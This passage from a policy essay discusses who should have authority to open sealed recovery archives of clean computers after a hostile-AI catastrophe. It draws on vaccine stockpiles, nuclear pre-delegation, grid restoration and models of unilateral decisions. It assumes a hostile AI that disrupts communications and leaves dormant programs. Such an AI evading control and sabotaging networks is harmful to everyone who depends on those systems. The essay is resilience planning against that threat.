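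The joint decision was the shortest step, even though its five days include any time the agencies spent waiting for missing information. Maffioli and Lu (2025), in *Allocation of Oral Cholera Vaccines in Africa*, found a similar pattern in 25 African countries between 2013 and 2019, with decisions taking 10.4 days on average and deliveries about 84. Their figures include preventive campaigns as well as emergencies, and a few very slow cases probably raised the averages.

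The group has a strong record of meeting its decision deadlines, according to *Reform of the International Coordinating Group for Vaccine Provision* (2019), but in 2016–2018 only 18 percent of approved requests led to delivery within seven days. Licensing and customs clearance by national authorities were a major cause of delay. An external evaluation of the group's work from 2006 to 2017 was meant to help improve its governance and make its decisions more transparent, according to WHO's *International Coordinating Group on Vaccine Provision (2017)* (2025). The reforms described in 2019 added outside oversight and defined who is responsible for each part of a delivery, but left the decisions to the four agencies. A body that controlled recovery archives would need similar scrutiny, since a region left waiting should be able to find out who is responsible for the delay.

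These figures are fairly encouraging for a global decision. A region would normally have its archive nearby, so it would avoid most of the shipping and customs delays, and a five-day wait for approval might be tolerable. But the region would still have to recognise that it needed the archive, gather evidence and submit a request. Those steps took a median of 26 days in the cholera emergencies, when no hostile AI was interfering with messages.

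Such delays can make approval useless. In Nigeria's 2017 meningitis outbreak, three states took an average of nine weeks, rather than the recommended four, to begin vaccinating after cases crossed the epidemic threshold, according to *Time delays in the response to the Neisseria meningitidis serogroup C outbreak*. Each week of delay in such an outbreak reduces the number of cases that vaccination can prevent by 3 to 8 percent. Pezzoli reports that the coordinating group turned down three requests for cholera vaccine because the epidemics were already too far advanced for vaccination to help.

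The worst-hit places may also be the least able to apply. Maffioli and Lu found that after an outbreak, countries with stronger institutions and countries outside a crisis were more likely to request and receive vaccines. Their estimates for the weaker countries are imprecise, so the size of the gap is uncertain. A ministry that has lost its computers, its records and half its staff will struggle to document its case for opening an archive, and a central body that insists on a complete application may leave it waiting.

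Uganda's experience is a point in favour of local stocks. During a 2018 cholera outbreak in Hoima district, the country applied to the coordinating group for vaccine, but the campaign could begin only after the outbreak had ended. In Bududa district, health workers started quickly with doses left over from an earlier campaign and seem to have shortened the outbreak, according to Bwire, Sack and colleagues (2026), in *Uganda’s cholera elimination journey in a cholera endemic region of Africa*. Two outbreaks are not much evidence, and the vaccine's location explains a good deal of the difference. A supporter of a global decision could therefore put an archive in every region but still require central approval to open it.

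### The South Asian food reserve

A more serious objection is that a reserve under joint control may never open. The usual example is the food reserve of the South Asian Association for Regional Cooperation (SAARC). Seven governments agreed to create it in 1987, and the agreement came into force in August 1988. *Lender of last resort* (Lama, 2015) reports that the reserve held 241,580 tonnes of grain by January 2002. It also reports that nobody had used the reserve, despite cyclones, floods, earthquakes and a tsunami in the region.

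The *Agreement on Establishing the SAARC Food Security Reserve* did not require a joint vote to release grain, so a deadlocked vote was not to blame. Each country still owned the grain it had set aside. A country in need could take grain from its own share if it informed the others and replaced what it used within two years. To get grain from another member, it had to notify that member directly and negotiate the price and terms.

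The conditions for drawing on other members' grain were extremely narrow. A country had to have suffered a severe and unexpected calamity that its national reserve could not cover. It also had to be unable to buy the food through normal trade because of balance-of-payments problems (roughly, a shortage of foreign currency).

In *The SAARC Food Bank for Food Security in South Asia*, Pant (2014) blames these conditions for much of the failure. No member had met them, although several had suffered food shortages. Pant also points out that the agreement created no institution to support the reserve's operation and did not provide for its costs.

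In 2007 the governments tried to fix the problem by agreeing to replace the reserve with a SAARC Food Bank, which was also meant to help with ordinary shortages. A country could draw on it for ordinary shortages only if its grain production fell 8 percent below its average for the previous three years. Pant found that no member had met this test in the previous two decades. Bangladesh tried to obtain grain in 2009 and failed because the members had not settled how the triggers and repayments would work. Members still had to negotiate terms for each request.

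The bank's board could revise the 8 percent threshold only if every member agreed. In November 2014 the region's leaders called for removing the threshold. Five months later an earthquake struck Nepal, and Lama wrote that nobody knew where the bank's grain was or how to draw on it. *Operationalizing the SAARC Food Bank* (Rahman, Bari and Farin, 2018) concluded that the bank had not delivered what its founders expected. In June 2023 participants at a regional event were still calling for its activation (Wardad, 2023, *SAARC Food Bank in focus*). An editorial in The Financial Express, *SAARC Food Bank needs right impetus*, attributed the bank's inactivity to politics.

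The bank may also have been too small to be worth the trouble. Pant calculated that an 8 percent fall in India's production would be 17 million tonnes, while the whole bank was supposed to hold less than half a million tonnes. India had about 45 million tonnes in its own public stocks. This helps explain why a large country would not bother with its share of the bank, but it explains Nepal's case less well, because Nepal had far less to fall back on.

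The South Asian case is therefore evidence that founders can write conditions so strict that nobody ever meets them, and make them very hard to change. A rule that archives may open only after "confirmed elimination" of the hostile AI could easily have the same effect, since nobody may ever be able to confirm it. The case is poor evidence that a joint vote will keep an archive shut.

### What the faster bodies settled in advance

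Supporters of a global decision can reply that other joint reserves have opened. The IEA's members have released oil together six times since 1974. Between 2006 and 2018, the vaccine group handled 291 emergency requests and approved more than 125 million doses. Both need all their decision-makers to agree, as the South Asian board does, so a reserve that requires unanimity or consensus can still be useful.

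The two faster bodies had permanent staff and had settled contentious questions before the emergency. The IEA had a formula for dividing contributions, and the vaccine group had an application form and deadlines. Payment does not delay vaccine releases to the poorest countries either, because Gavi, an international vaccine fund, pays for the stockpiles and eligible countries receive doses free. An archive body could likewise decide in advance what evidence it needs for each stage of opening, who pays to replace used hardware, which regions go first, and how quickly it must answer each request.

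Even a well-prepared archive body might face its first real request in the middle of a catastrophe, while the vaccine group gets regular practice. The vaccine group can also ask for a laboratory test to confirm cholera, but no known test could show that an AI has left every device on Earth. Members who disagree about whether it has might be unable to decide by any deadline.

The members' interests would also be less aligned than they were over oil. A region whose hospitals and waterworks still functioned would gain little from letting a stricken neighbour connect its machines, and it would bear some of the risk. Under a unanimity rule, it could refuse year after year and lose almost nothing. The vaccine group reduces this problem by leaving decisions to four agencies instead of the countries competing for doses. Regions might accept a similar body for archives, but trusting it with their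 last clean computers would be a much bigger step than trusting it with a share of the world's cholera vaccine.

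## The case for passing authority to the sites under set conditions

Local authority is most useful when nobody can reach a region, and global authority is most useful while a central body can still collect reports from everywhere. An archive's designers can combine the two by making authority conditional, so that the central body decides until the sites lose contact with it, and the sites decide after that. The designers can also divide the decision by stage, letting a site unseal its archive and run machines in isolation on its own judgment but requiring wider consent before it connects them. Nuclear command has long experience with authority that shifts in an emergency, and North American grid operators already follow different rules for isolated recovery and reconnection.

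### Always and never

A government wants its nuclear weapons to launch whenever its leader gives the order and never at any other time. Strategists call this the always/never dilemma, because measures that serve one goal tend to undermine the other. Arceneaux (2023) gives two examples in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*. Letting commanders fire without asking the leader speeds the response but raises the risk of a launch the leader did not want. Extra checks reduce that risk, but they take time, and an enemy who strikes first may leave the country unable to respond. An archive poses much the same problem, because it could stay shut when it is needed or open when it should not.

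In the early 1990s the political scientist Peter Feaver described two ways of handling the trade-off for nuclear weapons. Assertive control keeps the weapons under the central authority of political leaders, while delegative control gives lower-ranking commanders both the authority and the ability to use them. Arceneaux (2019) objects in *Beyond the Rubicon* that this treats the choice as fixed. Soldiers have to fire the weapons, so every state must hand over control at some point.

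Arceneaux therefore sorts states by when they hand down the ability to use the weapons. In his version of delegative control, commanders have it in peacetime. Under conditional control, leaders keep it in peacetime and hand it down early in a crisis, as forces mobilise. Under assertive control, they keep it until late in a crisis, often after heavy fighting. A region could copy any of these by giving its guards complete keys from the first day, a missing share when networks start to fail, or that share only when the central body has approved a particular opening.

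Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3* (NC3 is nuclear command, control and communications), likewise argues that every nuclear state eventually gives its commanders the ability to fire, and that the question is when. A commander may have this ability without the authority to use it. British submarine crews carry everything they need to launch, even in peacetime. Pakistan would probably hand over its battlefield weapons early in a war with India, because it cannot count on its communications surviving. China appears to withhold the ability until its leaders order a launch, even if that order comes only after a nuclear attack, and this requires great confidence in its communications. The right moment therefore depends partly on how long the centre can expect to reach its units, which may not be long if the attacker is an AI inside the world's computer networks.

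This makes conditional authority difficult to arrange. If the central body keeps a share of the key, it must deliver that share before it loses contact, or the site can never open the archive. If the site already has the whole key, the handover needs no message, but only a promise stops the guards from opening the archive early. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, make a similar point about weapons. A commander who must act when all contact has failed cannot depend on a code from the capital, and so can also issue an unauthorized order that looks genuine to everyone further down. A region could leave the missing share with a neighbour whom a courier can reach by road, but it would then depend on that neighbour.

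### Eisenhower's advance permission

In May 1957 President Dwight Eisenhower signed an authorization that let certain commanders use nuclear weapons without asking him first, and in late 1959 he approved detailed instructions for them. Planners call this pre-delegation. Feaver and Geers explain that it appealed to him and his successors because a surprise attack could kill the president or cut his communications before he gave an order. A nuclear war could also kill or cut off many of the people in the legal line of succession, which runs from the vice president through the leaders of Congress to the cabinet, and few of the survivors would be ready to run the war.

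Permission given in advance was also cheap, and it kept the decision formally with an elected president, whose written instructions stood in for the order he would have given. Communications that could survive every possible attack would have been prohibitively expensive, if engineers could have built them at all. These arguments apply well to archives. Putting a written rule in every vault would cost far less than building a worldwide network that a hostile AI could not enter or cut.

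Eisenhower's permission covered only major attacks, such as missiles fired at the United States or an assault on a major American force abroad, according to Burr (2001), who edited the declassified instructions. It lasted only until the commander could reach the president or whoever was acting for him. Eisenhower wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and he had the wording tightened so that nobody would assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". He also worried that commanders might pass it further down without his approval, according to the National Security Archive. A February 1957 draft, summarised in The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, limited commanders to the number and size of weapons they needed and required them to report to the president at once.

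The instructions also explained how a commander should establish that the centre could not be reached. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* required the Atlantic commander to identify every possible means of contact beforehand and be ready to use them all. He could assume that an attack on the United States had occurred only after establishing that communication was impossible. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* set two conditions for Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers, and both had to be met: an authenticated nuclear attack on the United States and no way to reach the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers.

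An archive's rule should probably require evidence of need as well as a loss of contact. A broken cable can also interrupt contact, and an adversary might cut the links to trigger the handover. The evidence would have to come from inside the region, for example from hospital and waterworks managers who visit the site in person and whom the guards already know.

People can interpret the same written limits differently. Feaver and Geers quote General Curtis LeMay, the head of Strategic Air Command, telling a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw Soviet planes massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. But the situations Burr lists from Eisenhower's instructions are attacks already under way. A guard who is certain that a catastrophe is coming might similarly decide that the first few failed computers were enough to justify opening the archive. No commander ever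 used the authority, so its history cannot show how well commanders would have kept to the limits in a war.

Getting the authority back could be difficult too. In theory it returns to the president as soon as reliable contact is restored, but Feaver and Geers doubt this would go smoothly in a fast-moving crisis. An archive's rule would need to cover the possibility that the links might work for an hour and then fail again. It could require a site that regains contact to report and to stop before the next stage, but allow it to keep running any machines it had already started in isolation.

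### Britain's letters of last resort

Only the prime minister can authorise the use of British nuclear weapons, according to the UK government's *The UK's nuclear deterrent*. Each new prime minister therefore writes four identical letters by hand, one for the commander of each missile submarine. Andy Burnham became responsible for writing them in July 2026, according to Il Post's *Quattro lettere su cosa fare in caso di attacco nucleare* (2026). A commander may open the letter only if a nuclear attack on Britain has killed both the prime minister and the person chosen to decide in the prime minister's place. The letters stay in a safe inside another safe, and officials destroy the previous prime minister's letters unread.

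No letter has ever become public. Forces News lists four choices a prime minister is thought to have: order retaliation, forbid it, place the submarine under American or Australian command, or leave the decision to the commander. When a journalist asked in July 2026 for documents on the options, the Ministry of Defence replied that it held none (Pashby, 2026, *Command options for PMs’ apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held*). The government has also not explained in detail how a commander would determine when to open the letter. Portal Obronny's *Nowy premier Zjednoczonego Królestwa i listy ostateczne* reports that one check may be whether the crew can still receive BBC Radio 4.

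Eisenhower gave his commanders permission to decide, whereas a British letter of last resort may contain the decision itself. A central body could leave a similar letter in each vault. The letter would not depend on a network, and an AI would have difficulty reading or altering a sheet of paper in a safe. The options reported for the British letters carry over fairly well, since the letter could order the site to open the archive, keep it shut, follow the instructions of a named neighbouring region, or use its own judgment. But its writer could not know which computers the attacker would control or which services would have failed, so a letter that set conditions and left the judgment to the site would probably be more useful than a flat order.

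Secrecy would also be harder to justify, because neighbouring regions could not tell whether a site had followed a rule that only its guards had read. But if the rule were public, an attacker could work out how to satisfy it. Feaver and Geers describe a similar problem with nuclear pre-delegation, where revealing something about the policy helps deter an enemy, but revealing too much helps the enemy defeat it.

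### How far the nuclear comparison reaches

Arceneaux argues that states which hand down the ability to use nuclear weapons early in a crisis make unintended use more likely, even if neither side crosses the other's red lines. To make weapons ready, leaders have to remove barriers that prevent accidents and unauthorized launches. An enemy may mistake the preparations for the start of an attack. Military officers gain influence just as political leaders are trying to calm the situation. The handover also comes as everyone becomes less certain of the facts and more likely to misread them. Narang gives the example of Pakistan, which might have ten red lines instead of one because, if contact failed, each brigadier with a missile battery would have to judge whether an Indian advance threatened the country's existence.

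Arceneaux considers late handover the safest arrangement in a crisis, though a state that adopts it may be unable to answer a first strike. His evidence is how Russia, China and North Korea appear to manage their nuclear weapons. No country has used a nuclear weapon after an early handover, so he is inferring how such systems would behave rather than counting failures. His reasoning about uncertainty still applies strongly to archives, because guards would receive their new power just as they lost their best sources of information. The danger of provoking an attack is smaller for archives than for nuclear weapons, since a region has little reason to attack its neighbour for unsealing a vault.

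The consequences of error differ much more. A nuclear weapon fired by mistake kills people in another country. A site that unseals its archive by mistake mainly puts its own stock at risk, unless other sites hold the same secrets or somebody connects the machines. A submarine commander who wrongly holds fire after Britain has been destroyed leaves few people there worse off, but guards who wrongly keep an archive shut leave their own region's hospitals without computers. So until the machines are connected, the "always" half of the dilemma deserves more weight for archives than for missiles.

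A region also has more time to decide, since it can usually wait several days before it unseals an archive and longer before it connects anything. Missiles can arrive within half an hour, so advance permission to use them has to work almost immediately. The region's rule can therefore require better evidence than Eisenhower could.

Even among nuclear weapons, Feaver and Geers consider the case for advance permission much stronger for defensive weapons, such as anti-aircraft missiles, than for offensive ones. This is because the defender has very little time, and because the missiles would explode mainly over the United States and Canada, which is less likely to cause escalation than an explosion on enemy soil. Even so, Eisenhower found it politically difficult to give advance permission for an action that endangered close allies.

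They reach a similar conclusion about cyberattacks. If commanders receive any advance permission, it will probably be to defend their own networks, partly because it is often hard to establish who attacked. By that reasoning, a site could decide alone to run clean machines in isolation, since that is defensive, but connecting them is closer to firing a missile over somebody else's territory.

Arceneaux's warning also supports dividing authority by stage. If handing over authority in the middle of a crisis is dangerous, designers can avoid it by giving sites the power from the start to unseal, copy and run in isolation. Others would keep only the power to connect. States may already treat parts of their arsenals differently. Narang suggests that India could keep central control of its land-based missiles until the end of a war while giving submarine crews the ability to fire from the moment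 they put to sea.

### Restarting a power grid

Many power stations need electricity from the grid to start up, so they cannot restart by themselves after a large blackout. Engineers begin with "blackstart" units, which can start without outside power. They use these to energize lines to other stations, start those stations, and gradually build separate islands of working grid, which they later join. If they join two islands whose voltage or frequency does not match, they can damage equipment or black out both again.

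The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the rules for this process. The American energy regulator approved the current versions, EOP-005-3 and EOP-006-3, on 18 January 2018, according to Morgan Lewis' *FERC Adopts Updated Emergency Preparedness and Operations Reliability Standards* (2018). NBEUB's *Reliability Standards* lists the same versions for the Canadian province of New Brunswick.

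A transmission operator runs the high-voltage lines in one area, and a reliability coordinator oversees a wider area that usually includes several operators. Under NERC's *System Restoration from Blackstart Resources*, each operator must have a restoration plan that its coordinator has approved in advance. After a blackout, the operator must carry out the plan, and the standard does not require it to seek approval again before restoring power to an isolated area. To restore links with other operators, it must follow procedures "under the direction of its Reliability Coordinator". NERC's *System Restoration Coordination* requires the coordinator to set criteria and conditions for re-establishing those links.

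Earlier rules were more explicit. NERC's *EOP-006-0* required coordinators to approve the rejoining of major islands so that the process would not burden adjacent operators. The previous version of EOP-005 also required operators to get the coordinator's permission. In a 2017 petition, NERC explained that it was dropping that clause as redundant because another standard already gave coordinators clear authority to direct operators, including when they rejoin their neighbours.

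The petition also shows that operators are less independent than the plans alone might suggest. During a restoration, the coordinator takes operational authority, assigns tasks and hands operations back gradually, so it could step in while an area was still isolated. Operators may still depart from a plan that is not working if their approved strategies provide for it.

The most useful idea here for archives is approval in advance. A coordinator has 30 days to accept or reject an operator's plan and must give reasons. Before a catastrophe, a central archive body could likewise review each site's plan for running in isolation, while it has weeks to ask questions. After a catastrophe, the site would need no further permission for the approved stages, but other regions would already know what it intended to do.

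The arrangement also requires practice. Coordinators must hold two restoration drills a year, and operators must have each blackstart unit tested at least once every three years, including its ability to start without power from the grid. Testing a site's sealed computers this freely would weaken the seal's value as evidence, so the site would need a spare set of machines for drills.

An island of grid can also supply customers before operators connect it to the rest of the grid. Isolated computers could be useful in the same way. A hospital with a dozen clean machines linked only to one another could keep new patient records and print drug charts, with staff typing in what they needed from paper. A region that planned for this could wait longer before taking the risk of connecting its machines to anything else.

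The comparison is weakest at the moment of joining. Engineers can measure voltage and frequency on both sides of a switch before they close it, but they have no instrument that shows whether a computer network is clean. The standards also rely on a coordinator being able to talk to its operators, and a hostile AI might prevent that.

Enforcement would also differ. A neighbouring region can veto a link to its own network, but it has no veto over a site plugging its clean machines into the suspect network of the site's own region. The designers could make this harder by choosing computers without radios and storing the network equipment in a separate vault, with a second lock whose key the neighbours hold, though the guards might still find a cable elsewhere.

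Reliability coordinators are also regional, and each must review its neighbours' restoration plans and report any conflicts within 60 days. Wider consent for an archive could similarly come from the regions at the other end of a proposed link, without a worldwide vote. Their consent would be enough if a failed connection could hurt only them, but not if news of a recovery could activate Gruetzemacher's dormant program on another continent.

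### One archive under both arrangements

Suppose a region's port and hospital lose their computers on day 1. The central body acknowledges the site's report on day 2, then sends nothing more until day 30. The staff need two days to copy the archive and seven more to test machines in isolation.

Under conditional authority, the site may act after fourteen days of silence if two essential services confirm in person that they cannot work. Under division by stage, the site may take every step except connection once it has that confirmation, which arrives on day 2, without the fourteen-day wait.

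| Stage | Conditional authority | Division by stage |
|---|---|---|
| First alarm | Day 1: the guards check the seal and report to the central body | Day 1: the guards check the seal and report to the central body |
| Unsealing | Day 16: the site decides | Day 2: the site decides |
| Copying | Days 16–18: the site decides | Days 2–4: the site decides |
| Running in isolation | Days 18–25: the site decides | Days 4–11: the site decides |
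| Connecting | Day 25: the site decides alone | Day 30 at the earliest: the central body and the region at the other end of the link decide |

Conditional authority delays the hospital by two weeks at the stages where a mistake would do the least harm to others. It then lets the site take the most dangerous step, connecting its machines to other systems, alone. If the central body returns on day 30 with evidence that the attacker is still active, the machines will already have been connected for five days.

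The rule would also fail if the central body stayed in contact but never decided. If the body in the story had sent a message every week saying that its members were still debating, the silence would never have lasted fourteen days and the site could never have opened. The rule would need a deadline for decisions as well as a limit on silence.

Dividing authority by stage gives the hospital tested machines by day 11 and keeps them away from the attacker. But if the central body never returned, the region could never connect, even if it had become safe to do so.

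A combined rule would reduce both problems. Sites would have authority over the first three stages from the start, but the power to connect would pass on only after a much longer silence, and then to a quorum of neighbouring regions instead of a single site. With a limit of 90 days, representatives of, say, three out of five neighbours could meet in person from day 92 and agree to link their rebuilt machines only to each other. They would have had three months to compare what they had found in their own networks, but a waterworks that could not run without an outside link would also have waited that long. Nobody has evidence for the right length of the delay, and a region that depended heavily on outside links would have good reason to argue for a shorter one.

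## How mistakes add up when many sites can open

Guards acting in good faith will sometimes misread their situation. If a dozen sites can each open an archive on their own judgment, there are a dozen chances of a mistake, even without an adversary trying to deceive them. How much this matters depends mainly on whether a mistaken opening at one site harms the others. If the harm stays within one region, its neighbours have little reason to interfere, but if it spreads, every region is exposed to the errors of the site with the worst judgment.

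### How one false opening could harm other sites

A leak from one archive endangers the others mainly if they hold the same unpublished software or secret keys. Shared keys would be worse than shared software, because the attacker could use them to pass off its own programs as trusted updates in every region. Connecting a machine from the archive too soon can also let the attacker take control of it and send messages that other regions accept because they know the machine came out of a vault.

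The harm may also be just a loss of stock. If regions plan to lend one another trusted computers, a region that has used up its own in a false alarm has none to lend. The others then have less backup than they expected, but their own archives are still sound.

A site therefore does little harm to others if it keeps everything inside the building, shares no secrets with other sites and has not promised anyone its hardware. Designers could make most archives meet those conditions until their machines are connected. Having many independent judges is dangerous mainly when they can connect machines or open archives that hold shared secrets.

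### Why the most optimistic site decides

In 1859 Thomas Austin introduced a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this as an example of the unilateralist's curse, which gets worse as more people can act alone.

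Their model has N agents who all want what is best for everyone. Each can take some action whose true value, V, is the same whoever takes it. Nobody knows V. Each agent's estimate is V plus a random error, which is independent of the other agents' errors and as likely to be too high as too low. An agent acts if its estimate is above zero. If V is really negative and each agent has a probability p of wrongly estimating it as positive, the chance that at least one of them acts is:

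P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and V is −1. A single agent then acts wrongly about 16 percent of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one does is about 50 percent, and with twelve it is 87 percent.

Nobody in the model is selfish or biased, and the average of their estimates may be very accurate. But the outcome depends on the highest estimate rather than the average, and the highest estimate tends to be further above the truth in a larger group. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overrates an item is likely to win it and pay too much.

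The curse also works in reverse when any one member can block an action, because the most pessimistic member then decides and the group does too little. Bostrom and colleagues give the vetoes of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council as an example, and treat the two problems as mathematically the same with the sign changed. The curse is therefore an argument against requiring every region's consent to a global decision, as well as against letting any site connect when it likes.

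The model fits some archive decisions better than others. It fits fairly well when twelve sites are deciding whether to connect, because whether the attacker has gone is a single fact that is the same for all of them. But regions differ in whether they need their archives. If eleven regions keep their archives shut because their hospitals still work, the twelfth has no reason to doubt that its own hospitals have failed.

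The model also leaves out self-interest. A region with failing hospitals would get most of the benefit of connecting and bear only part of the risk. It might connect even if it correctly judged that the world as a whole would be worse off, and better evidence would not change its decision.

### Three ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people who could act alone should hold back enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse, and describe three ways to do this. The most obvious is to share data and reasoning before anyone acts. This takes time and working communications, and people with all the same facts may still disagree.

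Sites that cannot talk to one another can correct their own estimates instead. A site's decision makes a difference only if no other site acts. So a site thinking of connecting should consider the case in which every other site has looked at the question and decided to wait. In that case, its own evidence is probably misleadingly good. In one version of the model, the best policy is to act only on an estimate above 0.54 when there are two agents and above 1 when there are four, although any value above zero would be worth having.

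*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examines how far this reasoning can go. If everyone else is holding back out of caution, their inaction is a poor guide to the evidence they have, and the case for acting returns. The post's solution is for agents to act on favourable evidence only some of the time. If there are 15 agents, each with evidence that is right 75 percent of the time, each should act on favourable evidence about 15 percent of the time. By the post's formulas, somebody would then wrongly act in about 43 percent of the cases where action was harmful, compared with nearly 99 percent if all of them simply followed their evidence. Nobody would act in 18 percent of the cases where action was beneficial. A majority vote among the same 15 agents would be wrong less than 2 percent of the time in either case. Isolated sites would therefore do considerably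 better by reasoning this way than by simply following their evidence, but much worse than by voting.

Exhausted guards also seem unlikely to do this arithmetic, and Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people usually can. Designers could do it for them beforehand by requiring stronger evidence from a site that connects alone than from one that casts a vote, and by raising the standard as the number of sites grows.

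The remaining method is for each agent to defer to a group or an institution when acting, whatever they privately believe. The agents can follow an existing law or hold a majority vote. If they cannot communicate, each can try to imagine how a vote would go. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, because the number of people able to act would no longer matter, though probably nobody would accept that rule.

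Voluntary restraint has a precedent. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could settle the safety questions together. The moratorium held until their conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work. This is encouraging for a global decision that depends on promises, but the microbiologists lost only some months of research, while a region might have to wait without hospitals.

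### Whether people need more discouragement

*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) accepts the theory but argues that existing institutions often already manage the problem. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, even if other researchers would not, because later trials exist to catch dangerous drugs. A similar argument applies to the early stages of opening an archive. If a site unseals and copies its archive too readily, the tests in isolation and the decision about connecting still follow, and either can stop the process before it harms anyone else.

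Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies. Connecting a recovery archive's machines after an AI catastrophe would involve all three. No later trial would catch a mistaken connection, and no institution has experience of correcting one. His objection therefore supports leaving the early stages to the sites, but it does not weaken the argument for requiring wider consent before the machines are connected.

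Hornbein (2020), in *The unilateralist’s “curse” is mostly good*, makes a broader objection. It argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, including loyalty to friends, fear of punishment and missed promotions, and that a general rule against acting alone would add to this pressure and slow progress. Many people, such as Harriet Tubman and the physician Ignaz Semmelweis, did great good by acting without approval. In Hornbein's view, anyone who wants to stop an action should point to the specific harm it would do.

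Hornbein's point about pressure is relevant to guards, who work under orders and would expect blame for breaking a seal. They may already lean towards leaving an archive shut, and if so, another warning against acting alone would make missed openings more common. But Hornbein also accepts that some areas, such as sharing weapons technology, call for particular caution, and the harm from a compromised machine on a shared network is specific enough to justify it. One of Hornbein's examples, Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false, is a case of restraint. A guard who followed his example would doubt the alarm and leave the vault closed.

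Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is not at all clear the world would have been better off if everyone had followed their advice. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, would presumably have lost a vote among the officials with access to them. In an earlier version, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas also admitted that their principle seemed to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and called this embarrassing for their argument.

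The 2013 paper offers several explanations. People may remember the successes of lone actors better than the failures, humanity may have been lucky, or people in the past may have been so deferential that the curse helped to correct the balance. The paper adds that if such deference persists, removing the curse alone could make matters worse. Rules for archives should therefore depend on the guards' existing habits. A region whose guards open archives too rarely should loosen its rules for unsealing before it adds any check on the guards.

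### Choosing how many sites must agree

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied the same trade-off in firms and governments. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1984) compares a polyarchy, where a project goes ahead if any one unit accepts it, with a hierarchy, where it must pass every level. With equally able judges in both, the polyarchy accepts more bad projects and the hierarchy rejects more good ones.

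*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) added committees, in which at least k of n members must approve a project. Raising k reduces false approvals but always increases false refusals. A hierarchy makes the same choices as a committee that requires unanimity, but it is slower if its levels judge in turn while committee members judge at the same time. An archive request that had to go from the site to the nation and then to a world body would lose time in the same way.

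Suppose twelve sites must each judge whether it is time to open the archives. If the right answer is no, each site has a 2 percent chance of wrongly saying yes. If the right answer is yes, each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly saying no. Their mistakes are independent.

Under local authority, all twelve sites correctly stay shut with probability 0.98^12, so the chance of at least one false opening is 1 − 0.98^12, or about 21.5 percent. Under unanimity, one mistaken refusal is enough to miss a real need, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9^12, or about 72 percent. With a quorum of seven, the sites miss a real need only if at least six wrongly refuse. There are 924 ways to pick six sites out of twelve, so the chance of exactly six wrong refusals is 924 × 0.1^6 × 0.9^6. Adding the much smaller chances of seven or more gives about 0.05 percent.

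| Rule | Chance of a false opening | Chance of missing a real need |
|---|---|---|
| Local authority | 21.5% that at least one site opens | 10% at each site |
| Quorum of 5 | 0.0002% | 0.0003% |
| Quorum of 7 | About one in a billion | 0.05% |
| Unanimity | Practically zero | 72% |

Local authority does worse here than a polyarchy would in a market. If one firm turns down a good invention, another may sell it to the same customers. But if a site wrongly keeps its archive shut, its hospitals gain little from an opening a thousand miles away. In a worldwide emergency, on average, 1.2 of the 12 sites would wrongly stay shut. Local authority does limit the damage from false openings, which usually affect one archive, whereas a mistaken quorum may open all twelve.

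The table also shows that a majority is not always the best quorum. Sah and Stiglitz prove that if members are more likely to refuse a good proposal than to approve a bad one, the best quorum is smaller than a majority, provided bad proposals are not too common or too costly. The sites in the example err mostly by refusing, and a quorum of five gives the fewest mistakes overall if real and false alarms are equally common.

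The quorum should be larger if false openings do more damage than missed ones, or if most alarms are false. By the same mathematics, when real and false alarms are equally common, a quorum of six is better than five once a false opening is about 21 times as bad as a missed one, and seven is better than six only once it is about 9,400 times as bad. Unanimity would need a ratio far higher than any planner could defend. When the sites really are independent, a few agreeing votes are already very strong evidence, and requiring more mostly adds refusals.

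*A rationale for unanimity in committees* also reports that theory and experiments have established that unanimity is a poor way to pool what members know, but it finds an exception when members face personal consequences for how they vote. Under majority rule, each member may hope that others will take the responsibility, while unanimity spreads it equally. Officials who feared blame for opening an archive might be in this position, but the benefit of unanimity would have to be very large to make up for missing 72 percent of real needs.

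### When the sites make the same mistake

These figures hold only if the sites err independently, and they probably would not. Engineers in different regions may use the same test for the attacker's programs, read the same reports or have learned from the same manual. If the test cannot find a dormant program, all twelve sites will get a clean result.

Suppose that half of each site's mistakes come from a cause that misleads all the sites at once. This cause produces a false yes at every site in 1 percent of cases where there is no need to open, and a false no at every site in 5 percent of cases where there is a real need. In all other cases the sites err independently, at rates that keep each site's overall error rates at 2 percent for a false yes and 10 percent for a false no.

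| Rule | False opening, independent errors | False opening, half shared | Missed need, independent errors | Missed need, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local authority | 21.5% | 12.4% | 10% at each site | 10% at each site |
| Quorum of 7 | About one in a billion | 1% | 0.05% | 5% |
| Unanimity | Practically zero | 1% | 72% | 50% |

When sites share some errors, the quorum misses about ninety times as many real needs, and its chance of a false opening rises from practically zero to one in a hundred. Local authority produces fewer false openings and unanimity misses fewer real needs, because errors that coincide affect fewer occasions. But under local authority, a shared false alarm would open all twelve archives at once. If every error were shared, all three rules would perform the same as a single site.

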